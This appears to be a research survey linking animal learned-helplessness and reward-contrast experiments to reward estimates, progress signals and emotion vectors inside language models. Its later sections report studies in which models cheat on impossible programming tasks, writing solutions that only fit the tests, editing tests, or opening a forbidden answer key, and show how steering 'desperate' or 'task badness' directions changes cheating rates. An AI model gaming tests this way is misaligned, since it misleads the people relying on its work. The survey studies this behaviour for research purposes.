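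The effect is harder to produce in rats. In *Learned helplessness in the rat* (1975), inescapable shock impaired rats' later escape when they had to press a bar three times, but not when they had to press fewer times. A rat that believes nothing it does matters should also fail when one press is enough. A defender of the theory could reply that shock triggers a single press almost as a reflex, so only the harder task measures whether the rat is trying.

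### Unsolvable problems and the question "why?"

Hiroto and Seligman (1975), in *Generality of Learned Helplessness in Man*, tested 96 students. Some looked at cards with two patterns and had to work out which feature, such as a square border, the experimenter had chosen as correct. For one group there was no right answer. The experimenter said "correct" on half the cards in a fixed order, whatever the student chose, and rejected the student's solution at the end of each problem.

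The students then had to find out how to stop a loud noise by sliding a knob. Those who had worked on unsolvable problems did worse than those who had solved theirs or had only looked at the cards. Other students who had first heard noise they couldn't stop were worse at solving anagrams. Three unsolvable problems did not significantly impair performance on anagrams, but four did when the researchers repeated that part of the experiment. Each group had only eight students, so the difference between three and four problems may be due to chance.

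The unsolvable problems are a less exact test of control than the yoked shocks because the students who got them also failed more often, which could itself have discouraged them. Students without control rated the first task as more frustrating (4.5, compared with 2.2 for those with control), but Hiroto and Seligman rejected frustration as an explanation because Amsel had found that it energises behaviour. That argument isn't decisive if frustration energises behaviour at first and gives way to passivity after repeated failure.

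People also differ in how they react to the same failure. Abramson, Seligman and Teasdale (1978), in *Learned helplessness in humans*, revised the theory to include attribution, a person's explanation of why she has no control. Tafet and Ortiz Alonso (2025), in *Learned helplessness and learned controllability*, describe three ways these explanations vary. A cause can be internal or external to the person, stable or unstable over time, and global or specific in what it affects.

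Suppose a student fails an algebra exam. If she blames her own stupidity, the cause is internal, stable and global, so she should expect to fail next year and in other subjects too. If she blames a bad night's sleep, the cause is still internal but unstable, and she has reason to try again. If she blames an unfair examiner, her failure need not lower her opinion of herself. The revised theory can explain why helplessness spreads in some people and not in others, but it requires much more of a system than the dogs' behaviour seemed to.

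### The reversal

In 2016 Maier and Seligman reversed their original explanation and proposed that passivity in response to shock is not learned, as *Is Learned Helplessness Learned* (2021) summarises. Baratta and colleagues restate the new theory, in which prolonged aversive stimulation produces passivity by itself and an animal can learn that it has control.

Two facts had been hard to explain with the old theory. Helplessness usually fades within two or three days, although a learned expectation should last longer. Inescapable shock also causes many changes that a belief about escape doesn't readily explain, including disturbed sleep, stronger learned fear and less aggression (some rats also become less aggressive after losing a reward).

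The new theory attributes these effects to the dorsal raphe nucleus, a small structure in the brainstem with many cells that release serotonin. Prolonged shock strongly activates these cells, and the serotonin they release increases fear through the amygdala and inhibits escape through the periaqueductal grey. The cells also remain oversensitive for a few days, which would explain why the effects are temporary. Damaging the nucleus or inhibiting its serotonin cells during the shocks prevents helplessness. A drug that activates the cells produces the same behaviour without any shock, so an animal can become passive without learning that shock is uncontrollable.

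The medial prefrontal cortex, near the midline at the front of the brain, can quiet these cells. Maier's laboratory studied its role in pairs of rats, using a procedure described in *Previous Experience with Behavioral Control over Stress* (Amat, Paul and colleagues, 2006). Both rats received 100 tail shocks, and each shock ended for both when the rat with control turned a wheel far enough. In a 2005 experiment with this procedure, the researchers temporarily silenced part of the prefrontal cortex. The rats with control learned to turn the wheel as well as usual, but their serotonin cells became as active as those of their yoked partners, and they later showed the same failure to escape.

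Silencing the region made no difference to the yoked rats. This counts against the idea that the region teaches them helplessness, because silencing it should then have protected them. The researchers later used a drug to activate the prefrontal cortex instead, while rats received inescapable shocks. These rats still escaped normally when tested afterwards.

The prefrontal cortex is also needed for immunization. Amat and colleagues gave rats escapable shocks and, a week later, inescapable ones. The earlier experience of control reduced the serotonin response to the inescapable shocks to about the level that escapable shock normally causes. Silencing the prefrontal cortex during the first session removed this protection, and so did blocking the production of new proteins there. Blocking protein production during the second session did not. This suggests that the experience of control leaves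 a lasting change in the prefrontal cortex.

### Using control without detecting it

An animal can escape successfully without its brain registering that it has control. Baratta and colleagues distinguish a goal-directed system, which learns how an outcome depends on an action, from a habit system, which links an action to a situation. Either system can support the wheel-turning that lets the animal escape. Blocking a type of receptor involved in learning removed the benefit of control in a region of the goal-directed system, but not in a region of the habit system.

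Female rats learn to turn the wheel as well as males, yet control does not protect them. They seem to rely on the habit system during the task. When researchers blocked one type of dopamine receptor in the prefrontal cortex, females shifted toward the goal-directed system and control did protect them. The original theory does not easily explain why females that could end every shock became as helpless as those that could not.

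Control also changes only some reactions to shock. Rats with control over the shocks release as much stress hormone as rats without it, and both groups lose some of their preference for sugar solution, so control doesn't simply make the shocks less unpleasant. *Perceived control as a resilience factor* cites evidence that people who feel more in control have smaller cortisol responses to social stress, but this is a correlation and involves a different kind of stress.

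In *Controllability over stressor decreases responses in key threat-related brain areas*, Limbachia, Morrow and colleagues (2021) scanned the brains of people in yoked pairs. When two moving circles touched on a screen, both members received a mild shock and a loud buzz, but only one could end them by pressing a button. The people with control had weaker responses in the anterior insula and in the bed nucleus of the stria terminalis, a region involved in anxiety. The two groups did not differ in skin conductance, a measure of arousal. Greater activity in the medial frontal cortex appeared only in an exploratory analysis with a looser statistical threshold. The experiment supports the claim that control dampens some responses to threat, but gives little support to the proposed role of the prefrontal cortex. Earlier human experiments had conflicting results.

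### Does the theory apply to missing rewards?

If helplessness comes from learning that actions don't matter, food given regardless of what an animal does should cause it too, as Seligman and Maier originally expected. Such food should be harmless if helplessness comes from prolonged aversive stimulation instead. *A Reward-Based Framework of Perceived Control* describes experiments in which young primates that received rewards regardless of what they did were later more anxious and explored less in new situations than those that had controlled their rewards. The primates that had control also coped more actively with stress. This suggests that learning about control matters even without shock, although comparing these two groups can't show whether control helped one or its absence harmed the other.

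Losing a reward is different from losing control. A rat whose reward for pressing a lever drops from 12 pellets to 2 still controls when it gets food, so its frustration can't come from a lack of control. In extinction the rat loses both, because the probability of food is zero whether it presses or not. When it stops pressing, it may have stopped only because it no longer expects food. To show that it is helpless, an experimenter would have to give it a new task where responding works and find that it fails to learn.

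The unlearned reaction to a missing reward may be vigorous rather than passive. Rats often run faster after finding an empty box, and pigeons attack their neighbours. But the dogs without control were also active at first, and typically kept pressing the panels for about 30 shocks before they stopped. Passivity could therefore still be the default after prolonged failure. A pathway from the habenula to the dorsal raphe could plausibly produce it, because the habenula responds when an expected reward is missing and also excites the dorsal raphe during shock. Yamamoto, Hirakata and Toda (2026), in *Neural signaling mechanisms in depression*, caution that the raphe contains several groups of cells with different effects on behaviour, so a signal from the habenula need not produce passivity.

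The experiments with unsolvable problems are hard for the new theory to explain. A few puzzles are much milder than 100 shocks and probably don't cause the same overwhelming serotonin response. *Assessing the relationship between the human learned helplessness depression model and anhedonia* still treats the lack of connection between actions and outcomes as central, and considers exposure to a stressor alone an unlikely cause. Human helplessness might well involve a learned belief even if the rats' passivity doesn't. In the dog experiment, five of the six most passive dogs failed every trial when Seligman and Maier tested them again a week later. A sensitivity that lasts a few days can't explain this by itself, though the box may have become a cue for the earlier state.

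If passivity is the default, it should be common among animals without control. But *Sex-Specific Brain Transcriptional Signatures in Human MDD* reports that only about 22% of mice become helpless in this kind of experiment. Defenders of the new theory could say that the other mice have a higher threshold for the passive reaction, but they would need to measure that threshold independently.

### Two lists of requirements

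For the original theory of learned helplessness to apply, a system must estimate how likely an outcome is with and without its own actions, and be able to conclude that the two probabilities are equal. It must carry this conclusion into new situations as an expectation, and the expectation must make it try less or learn less from success. The human version of the theory also requires the system to explain its lack of control, because the explanation determines how widely the expectation applies and how long it lasts.

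The new theory requires a system that reacts passively to prolonged adversity without first learning anything about control. The system also needs a detector that compares the same two probabilities, and a connection that lets detected control suppress the passive reaction. Immunization requires that experience can strengthen this suppression, so that it still works when the system later has no control.

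An experimenter could distinguish the two theories by disabling whatever part of the system compares the probabilities. Under the new theory, a system that has control should then become passive after prolonged adversity, even if its responses still succeed during the adversity. Under the old theory, a system without control should become less passive, because it can no longer learn that its actions make no difference.

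## Reward expectations and error signals inside language models

When a rat finds its dish empty, the reward it has missed is food. It is less obvious what reward a language-model agent has missed when its code fails a test, because nobody was going to give it one. During training, a program or another model gives each attempt at a task a score as its reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. At inference there is usually no score. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes writing text as a series of decisions that each add a token, and points out that this process has no built-in reward, so developers have to construct one from data.

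Some training methods also compute an explicit expectation of reward. Proximal policy optimisation, for example, needs a "value head", an extra output that estimates how much reward an attempt will earn. The algorithm uses this estimate to tell whether the attempt went better or worse than expected. Developers normally discard the value head after training, so it can't supply an expectation when people use the model. Other methods don't use one. The training loop in *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026), for instance, compares each attempt's score with the scores of others in the same group.

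A language model also predicts every token before it appears, but surprise at a token is different from surprise about reward. Surprise at a token is usually measured as −log p, where p is the probability the model gave the token, and it is never negative. If a model gives "passed" a probability of 10% after one test and "failed" a probability of 10% after another, and both words appear, they are equally surprising as text, even though the first is a good result for the task and the second is a bad one. An odd file name might be more surprising than either word and make no difference to the task.

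### Forecasts of success

The best candidate for an expected reward at inference is an estimate that the current attempt will succeed. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) trains agents to state such an estimate, c, at every step t, and defines what it should match:

c_t ≈ P(Y = 1 | h_t)

Here h_t is the history so far, and Y is 1 if the agent eventually solves the task and 0 if it doesn't. The target is eventual success because a long task can have many reasonable next steps, so it is hard to judge whether any single step is correct. If success counts as a reward of 1 and there is no discounting, a drop in the estimate from 0.8 to 0.3 when a test fails is a reward prediction error of −0.5.

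Without such training, agents have been poor at forecasting their own success. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested three models, all since superseded, on 100 programming tasks. For each task, a separate agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success before the attempt, during it or after seeing the finished solution. The estimates made after seeing the solution averaged 73% for GPT-5.2-Codex, which succeeded on 35% of tasks; 77% for Gemini 3 Pro, which succeeded on 22%; and 61% for Claude Opus 4.5, which succeeded on 27%.

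Claude's confidence usually fell during the attempts. Its average estimate was 58% a quarter of the way through and 17% at the three-quarter mark, which is below its true success rate. The fall had almost nothing to do with how well the work was going, since estimates fell by 46 points in attempts that succeeded and 38 in attempts that failed. So although it looks a little like the undershoot in negative contrast, it can't help an agent detect that something has gone wrong. However, these estimates came from an observer that the researchers had prompted to look for signs of confusion, and the working agent's internal activity might contain a better estimate.

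### Value neurons and dopamine neurons

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for such an estimate inside several models. Each layer of a language model passes a list of numbers, called the hidden state, to the next layer. Xu and colleagues call each position in this list a neuron. They left the language model unchanged and trained a probe, a small two-layer network, to read the hidden state after each token and predict whether the model's final answer would be correct. The probe learned by the temporal-difference rule, which moved its prediction at each token toward its prediction at the next, and its last prediction toward the actual result, 1 for correct and 0 for wrong.

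Xu and colleagues then tested the probe on new problems before the model had written any of its answer. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen problem the model will get right scores higher than one it will get wrong, which is 0.5 for guessing. Next they removed the probe's inputs, starting with those with the smallest weights. The AUC stayed about the same even when less than 1% of the neurons were left, and they call these "value neurons". They found the same pattern in Qwen, Llama and Phi models with up to 14 billion parameters, on tasks including mathematics, science questions, programming and following instructions.

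The early estimate is only moderately accurate. Across four models and two sets of questions, value neurons had an average AUC of 0.67, compared with 0.52 for the models' stated confidence. But question length alone gave 0.62, and for the smallest model it did better than the value neurons on both sets. Much of the early signal may therefore reflect how hard a question looks. By the end of an answer, the value neurons' AUC was mostly above 0.8.

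Xu and colleagues trained a second probe to predict the prediction error for each paragraph of an answer from the model's activity during that paragraph. To calculate the errors, they had the model complete the answer several times from the end of each paragraph. The share of correct completions gave the value at that point. If 7 out of 10 completions are correct before a paragraph and 2 out of 10 after it, the paragraph's error is about −0.5. A small set of neurons was again enough to predict the errors, and the researchers call these "dopamine neurons". In their examples, the activity of one neuron in the fifth layer peaks when the model finds a crucial step and dips when it makes a mistake.

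Those examples are clearer than the results as a whole. Averaged across all layers of one model, the correlation between predicted and actual errors was only 0.28, even after the researchers excluded every paragraph that changed the chance of success by less than 30 percentage points. With a cutoff of 10 points, it was 0.15. The neurons' names are only analogies. Xu and colleagues selected these neurons with trained probes, and they say the analogy does not establish any biological correspondence.

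### Removing one per cent of a layer

Xu and colleagues also tested whether the model depends on its value neurons. They used a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters that correctly answered 75.2% of the mathematics problems in MATH500. They set the top 1% of value neurons to zero in one layer at a time. For comparison, they did the same with random neurons and with neurons selected by Wanda, a method for finding the parts of a network that matter most. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

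| Layer | Value neurons removed | Random neurons removed | Wanda neurons removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0 | 77.0 | 74.8 |
| 3 | 13.6 | 73.4 | 48.2 |
| 4 | 29.4 | 73.8 | 67.0 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 74.4 | 73.4 |
| Average | 20.3 | 74.6 | 65.8 |

Removing neurons that a similar probe had selected for predicting the next token did no harm either, and accuracy averaged 76.4%. The value neurons are clearly important to the model, but this doesn't show that they matter because they estimate success. A model that had lost only its estimate should still solve some easy problems, so the 1.2% accuracy after removing the value neurons looks more like general damage.

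Xu and colleagues describe the experiments as preliminary and name two possible confounds. A probe trained on a different set of answers might select different neurons. The value neurons might also overlap with positions in the hidden state that always have very large values, which the network could need for reasons unrelated to reward. They partly addressed the second concern by removing several known kinds of unusually large or influential components. These removals cut accuracy on MATH500 by at most 9.4 points, compared with 38.2 for removing the value neurons, but they ran these controls only in layer 2, where removing value neurons did the least harm.

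They also found that removing value neurons from layer 2 hurt reasoning but had little effect on recall of facts. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, fell from 93.0% to 52.8%, while accuracy on two sets of factual questions went from 42.6% to 46.2% and from 27.2% to 24.2%. This would make sense if reasoning depends on tracking whether an answer is likely to be correct. But reasoning also takes more text, which gives any kind of damage more chances to cause an error. If damage spoiled one token in 200, about 98% of 5-token answers would have no spoiled tokens, compared with only 37% of 200-token answers.

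In another test, Xu and colleagues set the top 20% of value neurons to zero in early layers of a larger model, which shifted the peaks and dips of the dopamine neuron in the fifth layer. Removing the same number of random neurons had little effect. This is weak evidence that the two kinds of neuron form a system, since removing just 1% of value neurons had already crippled the smaller model. The paper thanks Nell Watson for an independent, preregistered replication but does not give its results.

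Training with reward does not seem to have created the value neurons. When the researchers compared the Qwen model with its version before reward training, 28% of the neurons in the top 1% of either model were in the top 1% of both, whereas chance would give 0.5%. If these neurons encode an estimate of success, the model had probably acquired much of it by learning to predict text.

### When a readable signal is an expectation

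Even a perfect probe would show only that a model contains information about success, not that the model uses it. Xu and colleagues used their dopamine probe to choose the most promising of four candidate continuations after each paragraph, which raised average accuracy on MATH500 to 72.3%, compared with 66.1% for choosing at random. In that experiment, however, the researchers' program, not the model, read the signal and acted on it.

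Agents also fail to use information that is much easier to find. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) placed ready-made solutions where agents would come across them. In over 90% of attempts on one set of tasks, agents saw a command documented as returning the complete solution, but they used it in fewer than 7% of attempts.

To show that a model uses an estimate, an experimenter has to change the estimate while keeping the text the same. The model should then act as if its chances had changed, for example by abandoning an approach sooner. To show that the estimate works as an expectation, the experimenter also has to show that the model compares it with what happens next. Suppose steering raises the estimate from 0.4 to 0.8 just before a final failure. The prediction error should change from −0.4 to −0.8, and the model should react more strongly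 to the same failure. Setting neurons to zero can't test this, because it may destroy the estimate without raising or lowering it.

The first of these tests has some positive results. Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, generated 300 conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and gets only "+1" or "−1" as feedback. They recorded the activity of Qwen3-8B as it processed the first paragraph after the player had discovered the rule. They subtracted the average activity before the dash from the average after it, and called the resulting direction the value axis. On competition mathematics problems, activity along this axis was higher when the model was more confident of its answer, and it dropped sharply just before the model wrote something like "Wait" and changed course.

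Steering the model toward high value made it less likely to change course and more likely to answer "yes" when asked whether its solution would be correct. Steering toward low value had the opposite effects. When the researchers asked whether the solution would be *incorrect*, the effect on "yes" answers reversed, so the axis doesn't simply encourage agreement. This is good evidence that something like an estimate of success affects whether the model persists. But it comes from a single model of modest size, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the way they built the axis may have introduced irrelevant features. For example, the tokens they counted as high in value always came later in the paragraph than the others.

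In *How's it going?* (2026), Han, Chalmers and Izmailov reached a similar result by training models with reward. The models moved through a maze of emoji, where some emoji, such as a ruler, brought a reward and others, such as a rolodex, brought a penalty. The researchers extracted one direction from moves that led to a reward and another from moves that led to a penalty. Steering with these directions changed how often models backtracked and how confident they were, even in models that had never seen the maze. The reward direction was also more active on correct answers to mathematics and general-knowledge questions than on wrong ones. Confidence doesn't fully explain this, because the difference remained among answers given with similar confidence.

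Neither study raised the estimate and then measured the reaction to a failure. Han also told a reader that he did not know whether the directions track the total reward of a path through the maze or only the emoji at its end. A signal that did not vary with the amount of reward would do little to explain contrast.

### Learning from rewards in the context

Researchers can also put rewards directly into a model's context, which gives the model something at inference that it could compare with an expectation. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, told Llama 3 70B to earn as many points as possible in a simple game. The model chose left or right to reach one of two places, then chose again to receive a reward. Each run had 30 rounds, with random choices in the first seven. The model often learned the best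 route. A learning algorithm that takes future rewards into account fitted its choices better than one that considers only the next reward.

The researchers then used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks internal activity into features, only a few of which are active at a time. One feature's activity correlated at 0.58 with the temporal-difference errors of their fitted learner. When the rewards or routes changed halfway through a run, the feature's activity jumped much as those errors did. Turning the feature off made the model play worse and less like the learner, while turning off a feature with little relation to the errors did not make it play less like the learner.

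This comes closer than the neuron study to showing that a model compares rewards with what it expected, because the model had to use the rewards and disabling a single feature interfered with its learning. However, a correlation of 0.58 leaves about two-thirds of the feature's variation unexplained. Demircan and colleagues also found error-like features in a task without rewards, in which the model predicted the next item on a random walk through a network. The signal may therefore be part of a general method for learning what comes next, which the model also applies to rewards.

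### A test based on negative contrast

The contrast procedure would suit language models well. Their weights stay fixed, so every run can start with the same model, and groups can differ only in their context. For example, an agent could solve short puzzles of equal difficulty for points, with the option to leave for another task at any time. One group of runs would earn 10 points a puzzle for 20 rounds and then 2 points a puzzle, while the unshifted control group would earn 2 points throughout. Both groups would have solved the same number of puzzles when the first group's reward drops.

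Suppose the controls choose to continue on 80% of later rounds. A shifted group that continues on 90% still relies on its old estimate, and one that goes straight to 80% has only updated it. A fall to 60% followed by a return to 80% would be negative contrast. The groups should also differ *before* the cut. If they don't, the agent may have ignored the payments, and a lack of contrast would mean little, as it does in mice that hardly prefer the stronger sugar solution.

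Further groups could rule out other explanations. If any change in reward disrupts the agent, a rise from 2 points to 10 should disrupt it too. A sensible agent might also leave because a falling reward suggests that further cuts will follow. Telling every group that the reward will stay at 2 points should remove that reason. To test the role of the expectation directly, an experimenter could lower the agent's internal estimate of reward just before the cut and check whether the undershoot shrinks. An estimate of the chance of success wouldn't be enough, since it can be the same for a puzzle worth 2 points and one worth 10.

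The experimenter should score what the agent does, such as how many times it attempts a hard puzzle, rather than rely on its ratings of how unpleasant the situation is. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026), four models gave lower aversiveness ratings after calling a tool named "reset_state", with an average drop of 1.51 points for Claude Opus 4.5. Ratings that shift after a call to a tool with such a suggestive name are poor evidence of an internal reaction. A July 2026 post, *Desiderata for functional welfare experiments on LLMs*, recommends looking for several measures that move together and separating a model's ability to register failure from reactions that go further than the failure warrants, which the unshifted control makes possible.

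Nobody seems to have published this test on a language model. Demircan and colleagues changed the rewards partway through some runs, but they had no unshifted control and did not look for an undershoot. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) reports a related experiment that switched the correct responses without warning. People and models both scored close to zero on the first trial after the switch. In some sessions they adjusted after one error, and in others they recovered slowly. This shows that an outdated rule can carry over, but the experiment did not reduce the rewards.

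There also seems to be no published test of whether language models persist longer after partial reward. Such a test would be easy to run, but persistence alone wouldn't show that a model had learned anything about frustration, because the model might only have learned that successes follow failures.

### Imitation

Human writing contains many accounts of people who work less after a pay cut, as well as descriptions of Crespi's rats. A language model could therefore show an undershoot because its context resembles the start of such a story. Williams (2026) makes a broader objection in *Do bots feel bad?*, arguing that current experiments don't adequately distinguish states that function like pleasure or displeasure from role-play, preferences and judgements about what is good or bad.

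Neutral symbols can remove some of this ambiguity. Han and colleagues chose emoji without strong emotional associations and obtained the same effects after swapping which ones they rewarded and punished, so the emoji's meanings can't explain the results. A contrast test could likewise replace points with arbitrary symbols whose value the agent has to learn. But this wouldn't rule out imitation entirely. *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* reports in its conference abstract that the effects largely persist when ordinary supervised training replaces reward, and that they appear in models before any maze training. The directions may have come from text about people who were succeeding or failing.

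Where a model learned a pattern is a separate question from how it now produces it. It might have learned from human writing to estimate its chances and to try less when an outcome falls short of the estimate. The estimate would then affect its effort, even though the model learned the pattern by imitation. Alternatively, the words "pay cut" might lead directly to the behaviour of a disappointed worker, with no estimate involved. To distinguish the two, an experimenter could use steering to change only the model's internal estimate of the coming reward, while keeping every word of the context the same. If the model's effort after the cut depends on that estimate, the context alone can't fully explain the behaviour. If the model still complains about the cut but no longer tries less, the complaints and the loss of effort must have different causes.

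## Progress tracking and reactions to failure in language-model agents

An agent may be confident of solving a task and still have no estimate of how much work remains. The value neurons found in some models concern only the chance of success. The software around an agent can supply some information about progress by keeping a checklist or counting tokens and putting the result into the context. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, describe a coding session in which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that it had reached 501,000 tokens and needed to be efficient. An agent can also write a remark such as "three of the five tests now pass" and read it again later.

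Internal estimates of progress are harder to establish. In *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models*, Raaschou-Jensen, Fierro and Søgaard (2025) divided the written reasoning of three small models into ten equal parts and trained a probe to identify which part a token came from, using the model's activity at that token. The best probe for each model was right 30% to 36% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing, but only 13% to 25% on reasoning longer than 16,000 tokens. The researchers also trained models to write their progress as a percentage while they worked, and the best one was off by an average of 16 percentage points in mathematics.

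In both experiments, however, "progress" means the share of the text already written. By this measure, an agent that tries the same failing command a hundred times has made 90% of its progress after the ninetieth attempt, even though it is no closer to a solution. Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues also warn that the probes may partly reflect a token's position and the usual length of an answer.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) comes closer to finding a measure of distance. It found that GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, encodes both its own location and the goal's as it moves through a grid, which is enough information to work out the distance between them. Carver and Scheier's theory also requires the agent to compare successive distances and judge its speed against a standard.

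Some open language models have an internal signal that rises with repeated failures. In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) had three open models write stories about everyday tasks, such as tuning a piano, that were going well or badly. The stories contained no cheating and were not supposed to use emotional words. The difference in average activity between the two sets gave a direction that the researchers call "task badness". They then told each model how many times its fix had failed and how many seconds the test had taken. Activity along the direction rose with the number of failures until about ten, then levelled off, but showed no comparable rise with the number of seconds.

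Unlike a reward prediction error, this signal at first grows as failures accumulate. But it doesn't yet measure how quickly an agent is approaching its goal. Two agents can both be on their fifth failure when one passes nine tests out of ten and the other passes none. Nobody seems to have held an agent's distance from its goal constant and varied how quickly it reached that point.

Signals of being on the right track can also respond to things unrelated to progress. Jiang and colleagues trained models to prefer an arbitrary word, such as "grapefruit". Activity along the value axis then rose when the models used the word. When told to use this word in variable names, the models wrote shorter programs with fewer comments, as they also do when steered toward high value.

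### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Sofroniew and colleagues studied reactions to failure as part of a larger search for emotion concepts. They listed 171 emotion words and had Claude write 1,200 short stories for each, without naming the emotion. The stories covered 100 topics, with 12 stories per topic for each emotion. For each word, they averaged the model's internal activity from the fiftieth token of each story onward and subtracted the average across all emotions. They also removed the main patterns of variation in neutral text. They call the resulting directions emotion vectors.

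The vector for "frustrated", one of the words, became active when Claude was operating a graphical interface that did not respond as expected, for example when a numbered list came out without full stops after the numbers. The "surprised" vector became active when a user mentioned an attachment that wasn't there. A model that distinguishes surprise from frustration would meet a requirement that is hard to test in many animal experiments. But these examples come from the transcripts with the highest activity, so they don't show how reliably the vectors distinguish the two.

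To test whether the vectors affect Claude's preferences, the researchers had the model choose between every pair of 64 activities and converted its choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector more tended to score higher (r = 0.71), while those that activated "hostile" more tended to score lower (r = −0.74). The researchers then steered the model while it read half of the activities. Steering with "blissful" raised the scores of those activities by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered them by 303. Across 35 vectors, the correlation between a vector's activation and the Elo scores was a good predictor of the effect of steering with that vector (r = 0.85).

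The most relevant experiment used programming tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass. In one task, Claude had to add up a list of numbers faster than Python's built-in function, which took about five times the allowed time on the largest list. The numbers in every test list rose in equal steps, so a formula for such sequences would pass the tests but give wrong answers on other lists. In one transcript, activity along the "desperate" vector was low during the first attempt and rose with each failure. It stayed high while Claude considered using the formula, and fell after the tests passed.

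Steering showed that the "desperate" vector can affect whether Claude cheats. On the list task, Claude cheated in 30% of unsteered runs, in all runs when steered toward "desperate" and in none when steered away from it. Across seven such tasks, it cheated in about 5% of runs with the strongest steering away from "desperate" and about 70% with the strongest steering toward it. The "calm" vector had the opposite effect, with cheating in about 65% of runs when the researchers suppressed it and 10% when they strengthened it. Sofroniew and colleagues did not report the same test with the "frustrated" vector.

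### What other models do

Smaller models have similar vectors, but the evidence about them mostly concerns the tone of their writing. In *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, Jeong (2026) steered nine models with between 124 million and 3 billion parameters, and a separate emotion classifier detected the expected change in 37 of 40 cases. However, the vectors for opposite emotions did not point in opposite directions. Even the best-separated vectors for "happy" and "sad" had a cosine similarity of 0.32 (1 means the same direction and −1 the opposite), whereas the similarity between joy and sadness in Claude was negative. Jeong attributes part of the difference to all activity in small models clustering around a few directions.

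Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, had models classify the emotions in Reddit comments. In most layers of Gemma-2-9B, the arrangement of the emotion representations matched human ratings of how pleasant and intense the emotions are. This confirms that models represent emotions in an orderly way when they read about them, but the study did not test how a model reacts to its own failures.

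Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues tested that reaction in agents by giving Qwen3.6-27B programming tasks with contradictory tests. The right response is to report that the task is impossible, and editing the tests counts as cheating. In the ten turns before the model cheated, task badness rose from about 3.8% to 6.1% of the overall size of the model's activity, while it barely changed in honest runs. By the last turns, it had fallen to 0.8% in runs where the model cheated, close to its level on solvable tasks, but was still 5.6% in honest runs.

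Cheating did not become inevitable at any threshold, since 73% of honest runs at some point reached the level at which cheating occurred in other runs. The table shows how often Qwen cheated on one task when the researchers subtracted different directions at the same strength.

| Direction subtracted | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| None | 97% |
| Nostalgia | 83% |
| Task impossibility | 80% |
| Hard task with steady progress | 77% |
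| Desperation | 64% |
| Task badness | 39% |

Subtracting nostalgia also reduced cheating, so some of the effect may come from any meaningful disturbance, though a random direction had no effect. Task badness had a much larger effect. On a second task, adding it raised cheating from 41% to 87%. The agents recognised that the tests were impossible at both doses, but those with less task badness kept submitting honest fixes for longer. More task badness therefore makes the agent switch to another response, whereas primary frustration in Amsel's theory energises the current one.

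The steering was about ten times as strong as the natural rise, so the natural state probably explains only part of the cheating. The result also varied between models. In GPT-OSS-20B, subtracting task badness reduced cheating, but adding it did not increase it. The signal was also as high in honest failures as in runs that cheated. Gemma-4-31B responded to steering in both directions on one task but not on another, where it was unclear whether copying a competitor's file broke the rules.

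### Repeated rejection

In these tasks the agent fails because of a test. A simpler method is to tell a model repeatedly that it is wrong. *Gemma Gets Help* describes a procedure in which the user rejects every answer, right or wrong, and another model rates the frustration in each reply from 0 to 10. Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026), in *Gemma Needs Help*, found distress-like replies in Google's Gemma and Gemini models but not in other families. According to a summary of *Gemma Needs Help*, 35% of replies from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model were highly frustrated, compared with less than 1% for models outside the two families. In one reply, a model announced an "utterly desperate attempt" to guess at random.

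The difference seems to come from the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Before that training, Gemma, Qwen and OLMo models expressed distress about equally often. The training made Gemma express distress more often and the other two less often. Further training on 280 pairs of preferred and rejected answers cut Gemma's rate from 35% to 0.3%. *Failing to Ragebait the New Gemma* reports several failed attempts to frustrate the next version, Gemma 4.

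Removing the expression of frustration might leave its cause in place. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examined this in Gemma 3 27B. Four rejections of ordinary requests raised the model's average frustration rating to 4.58, compared with 0.33 in matched conversations. In a separate test with 72 scenarios, seven rejections raised its rate of misbehaviour from 49% to 65%, mostly because it opened a forbidden answer key more often.

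The researchers then trained versions of the model to express less frustration and gave them the same conversations, including the original model's replies. Probes for frustration and desperation gave lower readings in these versions, and they misbehaved less, so the training had changed more than their tone. But they also misbehaved less after conversations without rejection, so most of the improvement was not specific to frustration.

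### Can frustration last through a context?

Sofroniew and colleagues found that the emotion vectors in Claude follow the emotion most relevant to the text the model is about to write. The vectors mostly don't behave like the sadness of a person who has just had bad news, which usually lasts while the person reads a cheerful sentence. The study also found that the same vectors represent the emotions of the assistant, the user and fictional characters.

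The researchers also looked for a signal that continuously tracks one character's emotion. They trained a probe on dialogues in which characters felt, hid or didn't mention one of 15 emotions. When a character with an unexpressed emotion talked about a neutral topic, the probe identified the emotion 39% of the time, compared with about 7% for guessing. But the probe responded weakly to ordinary documents, and its strongest responses were to passages with little emotional content, so the researchers doubt that it had found a lasting state.

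The researchers point out that the model may not need to store an emotion continuously, because attention can recover it from earlier text. In one test, a sentence described two people with different emotions, and the next sentence referred to both again. At each reference, the vector for that person's emotion became active again. In another test, a user said that a marriage had been going either well or badly, then described an anniversary party in the same words in both versions. A small difference in the "happy" vector persisted through the shared words and grew large just before Claude's reply.

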